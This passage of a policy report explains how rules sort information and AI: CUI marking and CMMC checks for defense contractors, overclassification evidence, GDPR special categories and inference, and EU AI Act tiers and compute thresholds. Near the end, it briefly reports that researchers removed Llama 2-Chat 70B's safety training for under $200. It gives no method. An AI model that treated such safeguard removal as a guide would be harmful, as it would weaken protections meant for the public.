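3. The clause points to NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Revision 2, which the Pentagon still uses, has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can open a file and using more than a password to log in.
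4. If the shop sends the drawing to another company for coating, that company takes on the same duties.

For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they met the standard. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check, and sorted contractors into three tiers.

| CMMC level | Information held | Requirements | Check under the original plan | Check now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
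| **1** | Non-public contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| **2** | CUI | 110 | Outside assessor for most contractors, every three years | Self-assessment every three years |
| **3** | CUI in the most sensitive programs | 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors | Suspended |

A rule in the Federal Register (2025) added a blank to contracts where the contracting officer enters the required level. The first phase, which relied on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 were due to be generally required a year later. The Pentagon suspended that step on 13 July 2026 because compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work, according to *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, adds that a companion memo told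 contracting officers to remove the outside assessments and Level 3 from solicitations, and from existing contracts when they were next renewed or amended.

The Pentagon had estimated that an outside assessment would cost a small company about $105,000, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment, excluding spending on security. It expected more than 76,000 companies to need an outside assessment. GAO had found that the department relied on private assessors without documenting what it would do if there were too few of them. Tiers reduce the demand for scarce inspectors only if few companies fall in the tiers that require inspection, and CMMC placed about a third of defense contractors in those tiers.

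The machine shop must still protect the drawing. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, a contractor at Level 2 must now assess itself every three years and affirm its compliance every year. It may leave some gaps open at first but must close them within 180 days. Government assessors will check only selected companies. A contractor that falsely claims to comply risks penalties under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government.

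All of this depends on the government marking the information. If the Air Force forgets to mark the drawing, the shop has to guess whether the 110 requirements apply. *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) describes contractors who are still unsure what they must protect and who is supposed to identify it. In *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026), an industry source says many contractors "don't necessarily know exactly what CUI is". The government is supposed to classify CUI, but when it marks CUI poorly, contractors have to classify it themselves.

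### How often do officials get it wrong?

The best measurement of secrecy errors comes from a 2006 ISOO audit of records withdrawn from the National Archives. From 1995 onward, the CIA, the Air Force and other agencies had removed more than 25,000 records from the open shelves because they considered them still secret. After historians noticed, ISOO examined a sample of 1,353 and judged that 64% clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were questionable. The agencies had therefore wrongly withdrawn at least about a quarter of the sample, while most of the rest had been on open shelves when they should have been secret. These figures are not error rates for government documents in general, because ISOO looked only at records that agencies had already withdrawn.

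Appeals provide a second measure of how often agencies withhold too much. Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document and, if it refuses, take the case to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Since 1996, the panel has released at least part of the withheld text in about two thirds of the documents it has ruled on. This figure probably overstates the problem, because people appeal the refusals that look weakest.

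The most quoted figures on overclassification are opinions. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress in 2004 that about half of classification decisions might be excessive. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Both had seen far more secret documents than most critics of the system, but neither had drawn a sample or applied a written test.

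Audits by inspectors general found much less overclassification than Kean estimated. Congress ordered the audits in the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which President Obama signed in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that some documents had unclassified information marked as secret, but found no sign of widespread misclassification. This finding is closer to Kean's estimate than it looks, because they measure different things. Kean was asking whether the information deserved protection, while an auditor mainly checks whether a document follows the classification guide, so a document that correctly applies an overbroad instruction passes.

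Officials also mark information too low, especially in email. In 2016 the FBI reported that 110 of the roughly 30,000 emails Hillary Clinton had returned from the private server she used as secretary of state contained information that was classified when sent. Very few of the 110 carried any classification marking. The agencies that owned the information judged whether it had been classified, and State Department officials disputed some of those judgments.

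There is less evidence on CUI. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2023 that the department was not effectively checking whether documents and emails carried the required CUI marks, or whether staff and contractors had completed their training. Three years later, contractors told the Pentagon that its marking was "inconsistent" and had created "operational friction", as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. These complaints came from people who chose to respond, and they do not show what share of documents is marked incorrectly.

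Official statistics may not fill the gap soon. NARA OIG's *Information Security Oversight Office Performance Audit* (2024), by the National Archives' inspector general, concluded that ISOO had not carried out all its duties for CUI and warned that it could have trouble ensuring that its annual data covered every agency. The cost of secrecy is also known only from estimates. ISOO's report for fiscal 2017 put it at more than $18.39 billion a year, according to infoDOCKET (2018), but that figure covers the whole system and does not separate necessary secrecy from the excess.

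### Why officials mark high

An official who marks a document too low can lose a security clearance or a job and, in the worst cases, go to prison. Marking it too high mostly inconveniences other people, who then need a clearance to read it and a secure room to discuss it. Copying the highest mark onto a whole document is also quicker than marking each paragraph separately. Hospital staff who wrongly cite HIPAA to refuse a request have similar incentives.

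Executive Order 13526 allows agencies to punish officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently overclassify information, as well as those who disclose secrets. J. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, tested this provision in 2011. Prosecutors had charged Thomas Drake, a National Security Agency official, under the Espionage Act, partly over an internal message congratulating staff on a success. Leonard concluded that the message should never have been classified and filed a formal complaint asking for sanctions against whoever had classified it, but the government sanctioned nobody.

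The False Claims Act gives contractors a reason to treat doubtful files as CUI, but each computer that holds CUI has to meet the 110 requirements, which gives them a reason not to check files carefully. Whoever chooses the class bears the burden of caution, as an AI company would if it placed its own model in a tier. The long record of overclassification is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would err on the side of caution.

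### What the remedies achieved

One remedy was to let fewer people make original classification decisions. In fiscal 2011 these fell by 43%, according to infoDOCKET, but derivative decisions, which copy existing classifications into new documents, rose by about 20%. Part of the rise may come from better counting of emails and other electronic records. The reform applied only to original decisions, which were well under 1% of the total.

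Reviewing the guides addresses the copying more directly. Obama's order requires agencies to do this at least every five years. In the first round, which ended in 2012, they cancelled or merged more than 800 out-of-date or redundant guides, out of about 3,100. That count doesn't measure how much information became public, because an agency can merge two guides without releasing anything.

People with clearances can also challenge a mark. The order encourages them to do so, forbids retaliation and lets them appeal to the same panel that hears public requests. But formal challenges are very rare compared with the tens of millions of classification decisions made each year. The person best placed to spot an error has to spend time disputing a colleague's judgment and usually gains nothing if the challenge succeeds. In 2010, Congress tried to provide a reward by letting agencies consider accurate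 classification when they award bonuses.

In 1995, President Clinton introduced automatic declassification, which does not require anyone to complain, though the first deadline slipped to the end of 2006. It puts pressure on agencies to review old files, but it also led to mistaken releases. After the Energy Department found nuclear weapons data in records that other agencies had released, Congress passed laws in 1998 and 1999 that required page-by-page checks of many files. These checks greatly slowed a process meant to release records cheaply.

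Training has the most encouraging numbers. In 2008 ISOO began grading how well agencies reviewed old records. It took off points for overlooking another agency's secrets, for withholding information without a valid reason and for sending records to agencies that had no say over them. It gave extra training to agencies that scored poorly. The National Archives reports that average scores rose from the high 70s to the high 90s by 2012. ISOO set the test and coached the agencies for it, with no comparison group, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the grading. But the program penalized excessive secrecy as well as careless release, which few of the other remedies did.

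### Attempts to replace or extend CUI

In 2020 John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, asked the White House to rescind the CUI order, the Federation of American Scientists reported, but the White House did not. A later White House review of information policy left some doubt about the program's future, but in September 2026 ISOO (2026) reaffirmed the program and revised the rules for waivers. ISOO also withdrew its 2022 notice about the review and reminded agencies that they must all have a CUI program.

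The Pentagon is reconsidering how it checks contractors, which is a separate question from what counts as CUI. Harper reports that its task force received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. Companies that assess contractors worried about how contractors would prove compliance without them. Respondents also asked the Pentagon to make its own offices mark each portion of a document and to publish standard guidance on common types of data. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

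A rule proposed in June 2026 would extend CUI duties to many more companies by applying NIST SP 800-171 to contractors that handle CUI for civilian agencies too. Lawyers told Starks that it could become final as soon as the end of the year. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a breach. An earlier draft allowed eight hours and included suspected breaches, while the Aerospace Industries Association wants 30 days. The Chamber of Commerce objects that companies would still have to report to a different contact at each agency, even though the 2010 order was meant to end the patchwork of agency practices.

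## What happens to the GDPR's special categories when sensitive facts can be inferred?

Personal data in the European Union carries no label like the CUI mark that contractors can look for on a drawing, so each organization that holds it must decide whether it falls in one of the special categories in Article 9 of the GDPR. A wrong decision can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. HIPAA does not apply to the data broker that noticed a woman's repeated visits to a prenatal clinic, but under the GDPR the broker would have to decide whether the map coordinates of her visits are health data.

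### The list and its exceptions

*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits the processing of eight kinds of data:

- data "revealing" someone's race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, or membership of a trade union;
- genetic data, and biometric data (such as fingerprints) that serves to identify a particular person;
- data "concerning" health, or a person's sex life or sexual orientation.

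"Processing" includes almost anything an organization can do with data, even storing it. The ban has ten exceptions, and the main one for businesses is explicit consent. Others cover medical care by professionals bound to secrecy, duties under employment law, emergencies in which the person cannot consent, court cases, public health, research, and laws serving a "substantial public interest". Churches, political parties and trade unions may keep records of their own members. The ban also does not apply to facts that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves.

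A shop can often process ordinary data, such as a delivery address, without the customer's consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the customer's own interests don't outweigh. Article 9 has no such exception, so once data counts as a special category, a business usually has to get explicit consent or stop using it.

The GDPR's drafters considered these kinds of data especially sensitive for fundamental rights because processing them could create significant risks (Recital 51, included in the annotated *Article 9 GDPR. Processing of special categories of personal data*). The list mostly reflects the grounds on which governments and employers have persecuted people or discriminated against them. For example, Dutch population registers recorded religion for routine administration before the Second World War, and the German occupiers then used them to find Jews. Most of the list comes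 from a 1981 Council of Europe convention, and the GDPR added genetic and biometric data.

The kind of data is therefore a proxy for the risk of such treatment. The list leaves out bank details and precise location, though a thief or a stalker could do great harm with them. The drafters also saw that the list could cover too much. To keep ordinary photographs of people outside the ban, Recital 51 treats a photograph of a face as biometric data only when someone processes it with technology that can identify the person.

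### Three judgments that widened the list

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled three times since 2022 on ordinary-looking data that lets someone deduce a sensitive fact.

The first ruling, in *Case C-184/20 Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law. OT, the head of an organization that received public money, had not filed a declaration of private interests and objected that the Chief Ethics Commission would publish much of it on its website. These declarations included information about the person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner", according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. The Court agreed that fighting corruption was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not properly balance that aim against privacy.

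It then turned to Article 9. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis explains that a partner's name is not inherently sensitive, but a reader can use it to deduce the declarant's sexual orientation. The Court therefore held that publishing the name counted as processing special category data. Article 9 could have been read more narrowly, because data "concerning" sex life might need a closer link to the sensitive fact than data "revealing" political opinions. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected that reading because it would have protected some kinds of sensitive data less than others. By the same logic, a wife's name reveals a man's orientation as much as a husband's name would, so the ruling potentially covers any record of who is married to whom.

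The second case, *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), began in 2019, when Germany's competition authority ordered Facebook's owner to stop combining users' accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps unless they consented. Meta collected that data through tools such as the "Like" buttons on other companies' pages. In July 2023 the Court held that a record of visits to a gay dating site, for example, falls under Article 9 if it can reveal a sensitive fact, even if the inference is wrong or the company doesn't want to make it. Users do not "manifestly" make such information public by visiting a site, or by clicking "Like" unless they have chosen settings that show the click to everyone.

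The Court also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, Article 9's ban applies to the whole set, even if only one item among millions is sensitive.

The third case, *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), was a dispute between two German pharmacists (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024). One had sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon since 2017. Customers entered their names, addresses and details of the products, and the other pharmacist sued because nobody had asked for their explicit consent. The Court ruled that this information was health data, even though a buyer might have been ordering for a child or a neighbor, which made the order weak evidence of the buyer's own health. A "certain degree of probability" that the medicine was for the customer was enough, and the same protection applied if it was for someone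 else.

Anna Fiorentini, a researcher in European law, argues in *GDPR Meets Unfair Competition Law* (2024) that this adds a test of probability to the earlier test of whether data is capable of revealing something sensitive. On her reading, buying a book about a politician could count as political data, even if the book is a gift. The Court gave no figure for the probability required, so a bookshop cannot calculate whether its purchase data counts as sensitive.

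*Lindenapotheke* also added a new kind of check on self-classification. The Court ruled that EU countries may let companies sue competitors for breaking the GDPR, and competitors often know more about an industry's data practices than customers do. This check is not available everywhere, and Fiorentini notes that a Dutch court had refused to let competitors sue on this basis in 2021. She also worries that a company could pay twice for the same mistake, once after a competitor's lawsuit and again after a customer's complaint.

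The broad reading has let regulators act on some serious hazards. In 2021 Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner for sharing users' data with advertisers without valid consent. Grindr argued that using the app did not reveal anyone's particular orientation. The regulator replied that using it strongly suggested that a person belonged to a sexual minority. A rule limited to explicit statements of orientation would not have covered that kind of evidence. Oslo's district court upheld the fine in 2024.

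### Two narrower tests

Before the Court ruled on *Lindenapotheke*, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended a stricter test in a non-binding opinion. He would have considered how reliably someone could draw the sensitive conclusion, given what the data contained, who was processing it and why. Fiorentini explains that data outside a medical setting might then not count as health data if its holder lacked the expertise to interpret it. Szpunar concluded that the pharmacy orders allowed only hypothetical or imprecise guesses. He also pointed out that asking for explicit consent could backfire, since a buyer might have to tell the pharmacy who the medicine was for.

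Britain kept Article 9 when it left the EU, but new judgments from the Court no longer bind British courts. Its data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, looks mainly at intention. Article 9 applies if an organization intends to infer a sensitive fact, or to treat someone differently because of the inference, however uncertain that inference is. For example, many surnames suggest a religion or an ethnic origin, but a company can keep an ordinary customer list without treating every name as sensitive. If it uses those surnames to target advertisements at members of one religion, it is processing special category data.

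The table shows the results of applying the three tests to the same data. The Court has ruled on the medicine and the partner's name, and Szpunar has also addressed the medicine. The other answers follow from the tests but are not official rulings.

| Data | Court of Justice | Szpunar | UK regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order for a non-prescription medicine** | Covered | Not covered, because the inference is too uncertain | Covered if the seller uses it to infer illness |
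| **Partner's name in a public declaration** | Covered | Probably covered, because the inference is reliable | Covered if someone uses it to infer orientation |
| **Repeated visits to a prenatal clinic** | Probably covered | Depends on how clear the pattern is and who holds it | Covered if a broker sells a list of likely mothers |

The British test is the easiest for an honest business to apply, because the business knows what it is trying to do. But a company's intentions can change after it collects the data, and a thief who steals the data may have different ones. Intention is also hard to establish when software chooses who sees an advertisement. A program that looks for people likely to buy prams may end up targeting pregnant women without anyone asking it to. Szpunar's test does not depend on motive, but it gives less protection against a company that seems unable to interpret its data,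 even though better software can quickly make the company able to do so.

### Why a list must expand or leak

The three tests disagree because a sensitive fact often cannot be traced to any single piece of data. Suppose that 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant, and that pregnant customers are five times as likely as others to buy each of three products: unscented lotion, a mineral supplement and large bags of cotton wool. If the purchases are otherwise unrelated, each one multiplies the odds of pregnancy by five. After *n* of these purchases, the odds are

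(2 / 98) × 5<sup>*n*</sup>

| Products bought | Probability that the customer is pregnant |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One | 9% |
| Two | 34% |
| All three | 72% |

These numbers are invented, but The New York Times reported in 2012 that the US retailer Target had used purchases of about 25 products to estimate which customers were pregnant.

None of the three products reveals the customer's pregnancy by itself, so no list of sensitive products would protect her. If lawmakers cover everything that might contribute to the inference, the rules for health data apply to lotion and the list becomes overbroad. If they cover only data that is revealing by itself, the list is underinclusive, because the shop can still infer the pregnancy from unlisted data. The Court has chosen broader coverage, while Szpunar and the UK regulator accept that more sensitive facts will be inferred from data the rules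 don't cover.

A numerical cutoff would not remove the choice. If the law covered any inference that was more than 50% certain, the receipt for lotion would be ordinary data until the customer bought the other two products. Its class would depend on what else the shop knew, and could change if the shop bought data from someone else. US officials face a similar problem with facts that are harmless separately but damaging together, and they can classify the whole collection. But they have to notice the collection first, and a retailer's collection grows with every sale.

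Computers have made such inferences easy. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published an analysis of the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Given the Likes of one gay man and one heterosexual man, their model could identify the gay man 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mostly on Likes that seemed unrelated to sexuality. The model could be wrong about more than 12% of the men it labeled gay, because heterosexual men are far more numerous and even a low error rate among them would produce many false labels. Mislabeled men could still lose a job or face violence, which is a good reason for the Court's refusal to consider whether an inference is correct.

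### Solove's case against lists

Daniel Solove, who helped design the three-level scheme for identifiable data, thinks that lists of sensitive data are a "dead end". The argument in Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The categories are arbitrary, and no coherent theory explains which kinds of data belong on the list.
2. Their edges are blurry, and organizations can use ordinary data to reach many of the same sensitive facts.
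3. Machine learning can infer sensitive facts from most ordinary data.
4. Many privacy laws also protect data that allows such inferences, so nearly all personal data is arguably sensitive.
5. Most organizations are therefore already breaking these laws on a vast scale.
6. The nature of data tells lawmakers nothing useful on its own. What matters is how people use it, so the law should match its protections to the harm and risk of collecting, using and sharing it.

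The charge of arbitrariness is partly right. California's list of sensitive data includes precise location and account passwords, which the GDPR's does not. But lawmakers can have reasons for a list without agreeing on every item. Paul Ohm, another American law professor, argued in 2015 that information is sensitive when it can lead to serious harm, the harm is likely enough, people usually share the information in confidence, and the risk worries most of the public. He used these factors to argue for protecting precise location as well, so lawmakers can correct a list without abandoning it.

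Solove's point about inference is harder to answer, because the Court has accepted most of it. His argument is weakest where it moves from "most data allows inferences" to "nearly all personal data is sensitive". A purchase that raises the estimated chance of pregnancy from 2% to 9% allows an inference, but a court might not find in it the "certain degree of probability" that *Lindenapotheke* mentions. The claim that most organizations are breaking the law is also an interpretation of the rules, not a count of violations. Still, if it is even partly right, regulators cannot pursue everyone and must choose whom to punish. Companies then have to guess what regulators care about and lose much of the certainty that a list of special categories is meant to provide.

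Defenders of lists can reply that a list is easy to apply in clear cases. A clerk can see that a blood test result is health data without estimating what harm might follow. Organizations can also know from a list what regulators will punish, as drivers can from Schauer's speed limit. This reply works well for blood tests, union membership cards and other data in which the sensitive fact is explicit, but badly for web visits and shopping baskets, where the clerk would have to estimate a probability anyway.

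Another reply is that a list protects people before anyone can show harm. An official who assessed the Dutch registers in 1935 might have found no harm and little risk, and by the time the danger was clear, the data had already been collected. Courts can also take a narrow view of harm. In a case decided in 2021, a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The US Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them sue for damages, because the bureau had not sent the others' reports to any outside business during the period at issue.

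Solove can answer that the proposal concerns risk as well as harm, and that a regulator can act before anyone gets hurt. Solove has also criticized the Supreme Court's decision. But the company that wants to use the data would usually be the one estimating the risk. HIPAA's expert determination already works this way, since the hospital picks its own expert. A company that profits from an inference has an even stronger reason to call the risk small.

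Combining a list with a risk assessment is probably better than using either alone. The GDPR already requires organizations to assess the risks before they process special categories on a large scale, and before other processing that is likely to be high-risk. The list is then a first filter, the role that Heim and Koessler give to training compute, and the assessment can catch some of what the list misses. The combination does not solve the problem of inference, though, because the special categories are also subject to a ban, and the Court keeps widening it.

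### The attempt to revise Article 9

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes it as an attempt to cut business costs by amending the GDPR, the AI Act, the Data Act and the rules on cookies. A draft leaked earlier that month would have limited most of the special categories to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact. That would have undone much of the *OT* judgment, because data from which a sensitive fact can only be inferred would have lost the extra protection in most categories. The Commission left this change out of the published proposal.

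It proposed an exception for AI instead. Developers train large models on text from the web, which inevitably includsome people's illnesses, beliefs and love lives. Under *Meta Platforms*, a developer that collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them must treat the whole collection as sensitive, and it cannot realistically ask millions of strangers for explicit consent. The proposed exception would let developers use the collection if they tried to avoid gathering sensitive data and removed any they found. Where removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

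In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities were fairly open to the AI exception but asked for clearer limits on it. They objected much more strongly to a separate proposal to narrow the definition of personal data, which would have taken some data outside the GDPR altogether. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

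The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It kept the existing definition of personal data. It also kept a form of the AI exception, which allows sensitive data in a training set only if it is incidental and residual (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Developers may not collect such data on purpose. They must delete any they find or, if that is technically impossible, stop it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

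This exception relies on developers to recognize sensitive data, which brings back the disagreement about inference. A developer that followed the *OT* judgment literally would have to delete every wedding announcement from its training set. In practice developers will probably search for obvious items, such as diagnoses attached to names, and so apply a narrower test than the Court's. Deleting text also does not stop a model from inferring what it said. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave people's Reddit posts to GPT-4, a model since overtaken by newer ones, and asked it to guess details such as their city, income and sex. Its first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Few of those details are special categories, but a model could infer illness or religion in the same way.

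The Council's text would also take some pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the name, out of Article 9. The data would not count as personal data for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind the codes, so a company could receive coded patient records without having to follow the special category rules. The rules would apply again if it passed the records to someone who could identify the patients, according to Cornelißen, and a contractor that processes data on another organization's behalf would always stay under the GDPR. Protection would therefore depend partly on who holds the data, as it does under HIPAA.

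The loudest criticism concerns a different article, which says that developers may rely on legitimate interest to use personal data for AI. The privacy campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights. Cornelißen finds the text less drastic because developers would still have to weigh their interests against those rights, and people could object. The dispute matters less for special categories because legitimate interest does not lift the Article 9 ban, so developers would still need the narrower exception.

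Member states were also divided. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia complained that a special rule for AI breaks the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Germany wanted to go further and exempt certain "low-risk" companies, nonprofits and individuals from the GDPR, which observers considered unrealistic. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

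None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. It can then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. The two members leading the work, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, have more than 1,500 amendments to go through. Ströbele Romero reports that Kaljurand rules out compromises on data protection, while Salla wants real deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. Until the law changes, the Court's broad reading of Article 9 applies to AI training as it does to other uses of personal data.

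## Where do AI laws draw their lines?

The EU's AI Act has a list that works much like the GDPR's special categories, but it covers uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, instead of kinds of data. The Act also sorts AI models by training compute, as laws in California, New York and Illinois do. Lawmakers have so far sorted AI by four features.

| Feature | What it stands for | What it takes to check |
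|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Who could be harmed, and how badly | Reading the product's documents and advertising, and watching for new uses after the sale |
| **Training compute** | What the model can do | An estimate that the developer can make before training starts |
| **Company size** | Ability to pay for compliance and, very roughly, how many people use the product | A look at the company's accounts |
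| **Designation by an authority** | Capability and reach together | Expert staff, evidence about the model, and a chance for the company to object |

An AI system's use is a good proxy for harms such as discrimination, because a hiring tool can treat thousands of applicants unfairly whether it runs on a small model or a large one. Use is a weaker proxy for the harms of a general-purpose model, because users decide what to do with it.

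For language models, a common estimate of training compute in FLOP is

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens takes about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Company size is a poor measure of hazard, since a ten-person company can release a dangerous model. Lawmakers use it mainly to spare small companies the cost of compliance. Having officials designate models comes closest to judging hazard directly, but it is slow, and an official first has to notice the model.

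### Banned and high-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules sort uses into tiers, although each tier is itself a list of categories. The top tier bans uses such as social scoring, most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet to build face recognition databases.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the EU's Digital Omnibus, became law in July 2026. It added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material and on AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A company may not sell a system intended for either purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards. The same image generator can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its safeguards.

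The next tier is high-risk AI, which a system can enter in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as certain medical devices, or a safety component of one. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only particular uses within each area count, such as screening job applicants in employment.

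Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and market them under their own names, must manage the risks of a high-risk system, check the quality of its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most providers of Annex III systems will check their own compliance, with biometric systems the main exception. The Omnibus delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, largely because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

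The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which lawmakers considered overbroad. AI in a product no longer counts as one if it only improves convenience, performance or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. Below the high-risk tier, the Act requires chatbots to tell users that they are AI and generators of synthetic media to mark their output. It places few requirements on most other AI systems.

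### The exemption that providers assess themselves

A system on the Annex III list can avoid the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, it must also meet at least one of four conditions, illustrated here with recruitment software:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing applications under the job they mention.
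- It improves something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a manager becoming stricter, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating CVs.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. A tool that scores job applicants therefore cannot use the exemption.

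The law firm Freshfields describes the exemption as a self-declaration. The provider documents its reasons before selling the system and registers it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it after data protection authorities objected, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. They did shorten the form, so providers no longer have to summarize their reasons in the database, but they must still name the condition they rely on. A national regulator can ask for the full assessment.

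This is better than HIPAA's expert determination in one respect. US regulators have no list of the hospitals that have declared their data de-identified, but European regulators will have a list of exempt systems and can choose which to check. They will still have to request each provider's reasoning before they can tell which claims look weak.

The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to explain the exemption and later issued its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). Paul, Weiss explain that the draft interprets the exemption narrowly. If several AI agents work together, the provider must assess the combined system, even if each agent does only a minor task. A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising or technical examples show customers how to carry them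 out.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which a customer can build into almost any product. It describes them as showing "significant generality" but gives no test for this. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text.

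A model's actual abilities can override this test. A system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and a broadly capable model can be general-purpose even if its training compute falls below the cutoff. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable test for now. It first proposed a cutoff of 10<sup>22</sup>, then raised it after concluding that some of the models it had based that figure on were academic projects, unlike the commercial models it wanted to cover.

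Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A higher tier covers models with "systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers of models in this tier must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

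According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in this tier once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European Commission describes what its provider must do:

1. Estimate the compute before the main training run begins, and keep watching the total afterwards.
2. Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the cutoff. This can happen before training ends.
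3. Meet the extra duties, even while arguing that the model does not belong in the tier. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as poor benchmark scores.
4. Notify the Commission again if it accepts the argument and the facts later change.

A provider can't leave the tier by showing that it has good safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that the model is less capable. Under the new ban on intimate images, however, good safeguards can keep an image generator legal.

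As the most advanced models improve, more models will exceed the fixed cutoff without being near the frontier, and more providers will have good grounds to contest their classification.

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the cutoff. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors in Annex XIII of the Act:

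- the number of parameters, and the size and quality of the training data;
- training compute, or related figures such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- test results, autonomy and access to tools;
- reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model;
- the number of registered individual users.

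The Act gives these factors no weights or passing scores. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but must give new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

### When someone else modifies a model

The Commission treats later training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version, with its own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that if the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other general-purpose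 model.

If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and lets anyone download it, another company becomes responsible for a modified version only if it uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a third of the original amount, to make the changes. This protects small companies that adapt large models for ordinary purposes, but it misses some cheap and dangerous changes. Researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200, using far less than a third of its original compute. The compute used to modify a model may indicate how many new skills it has gained, but it is a poor guide to whether someone has removed its protections.

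### California, New York and Illinois

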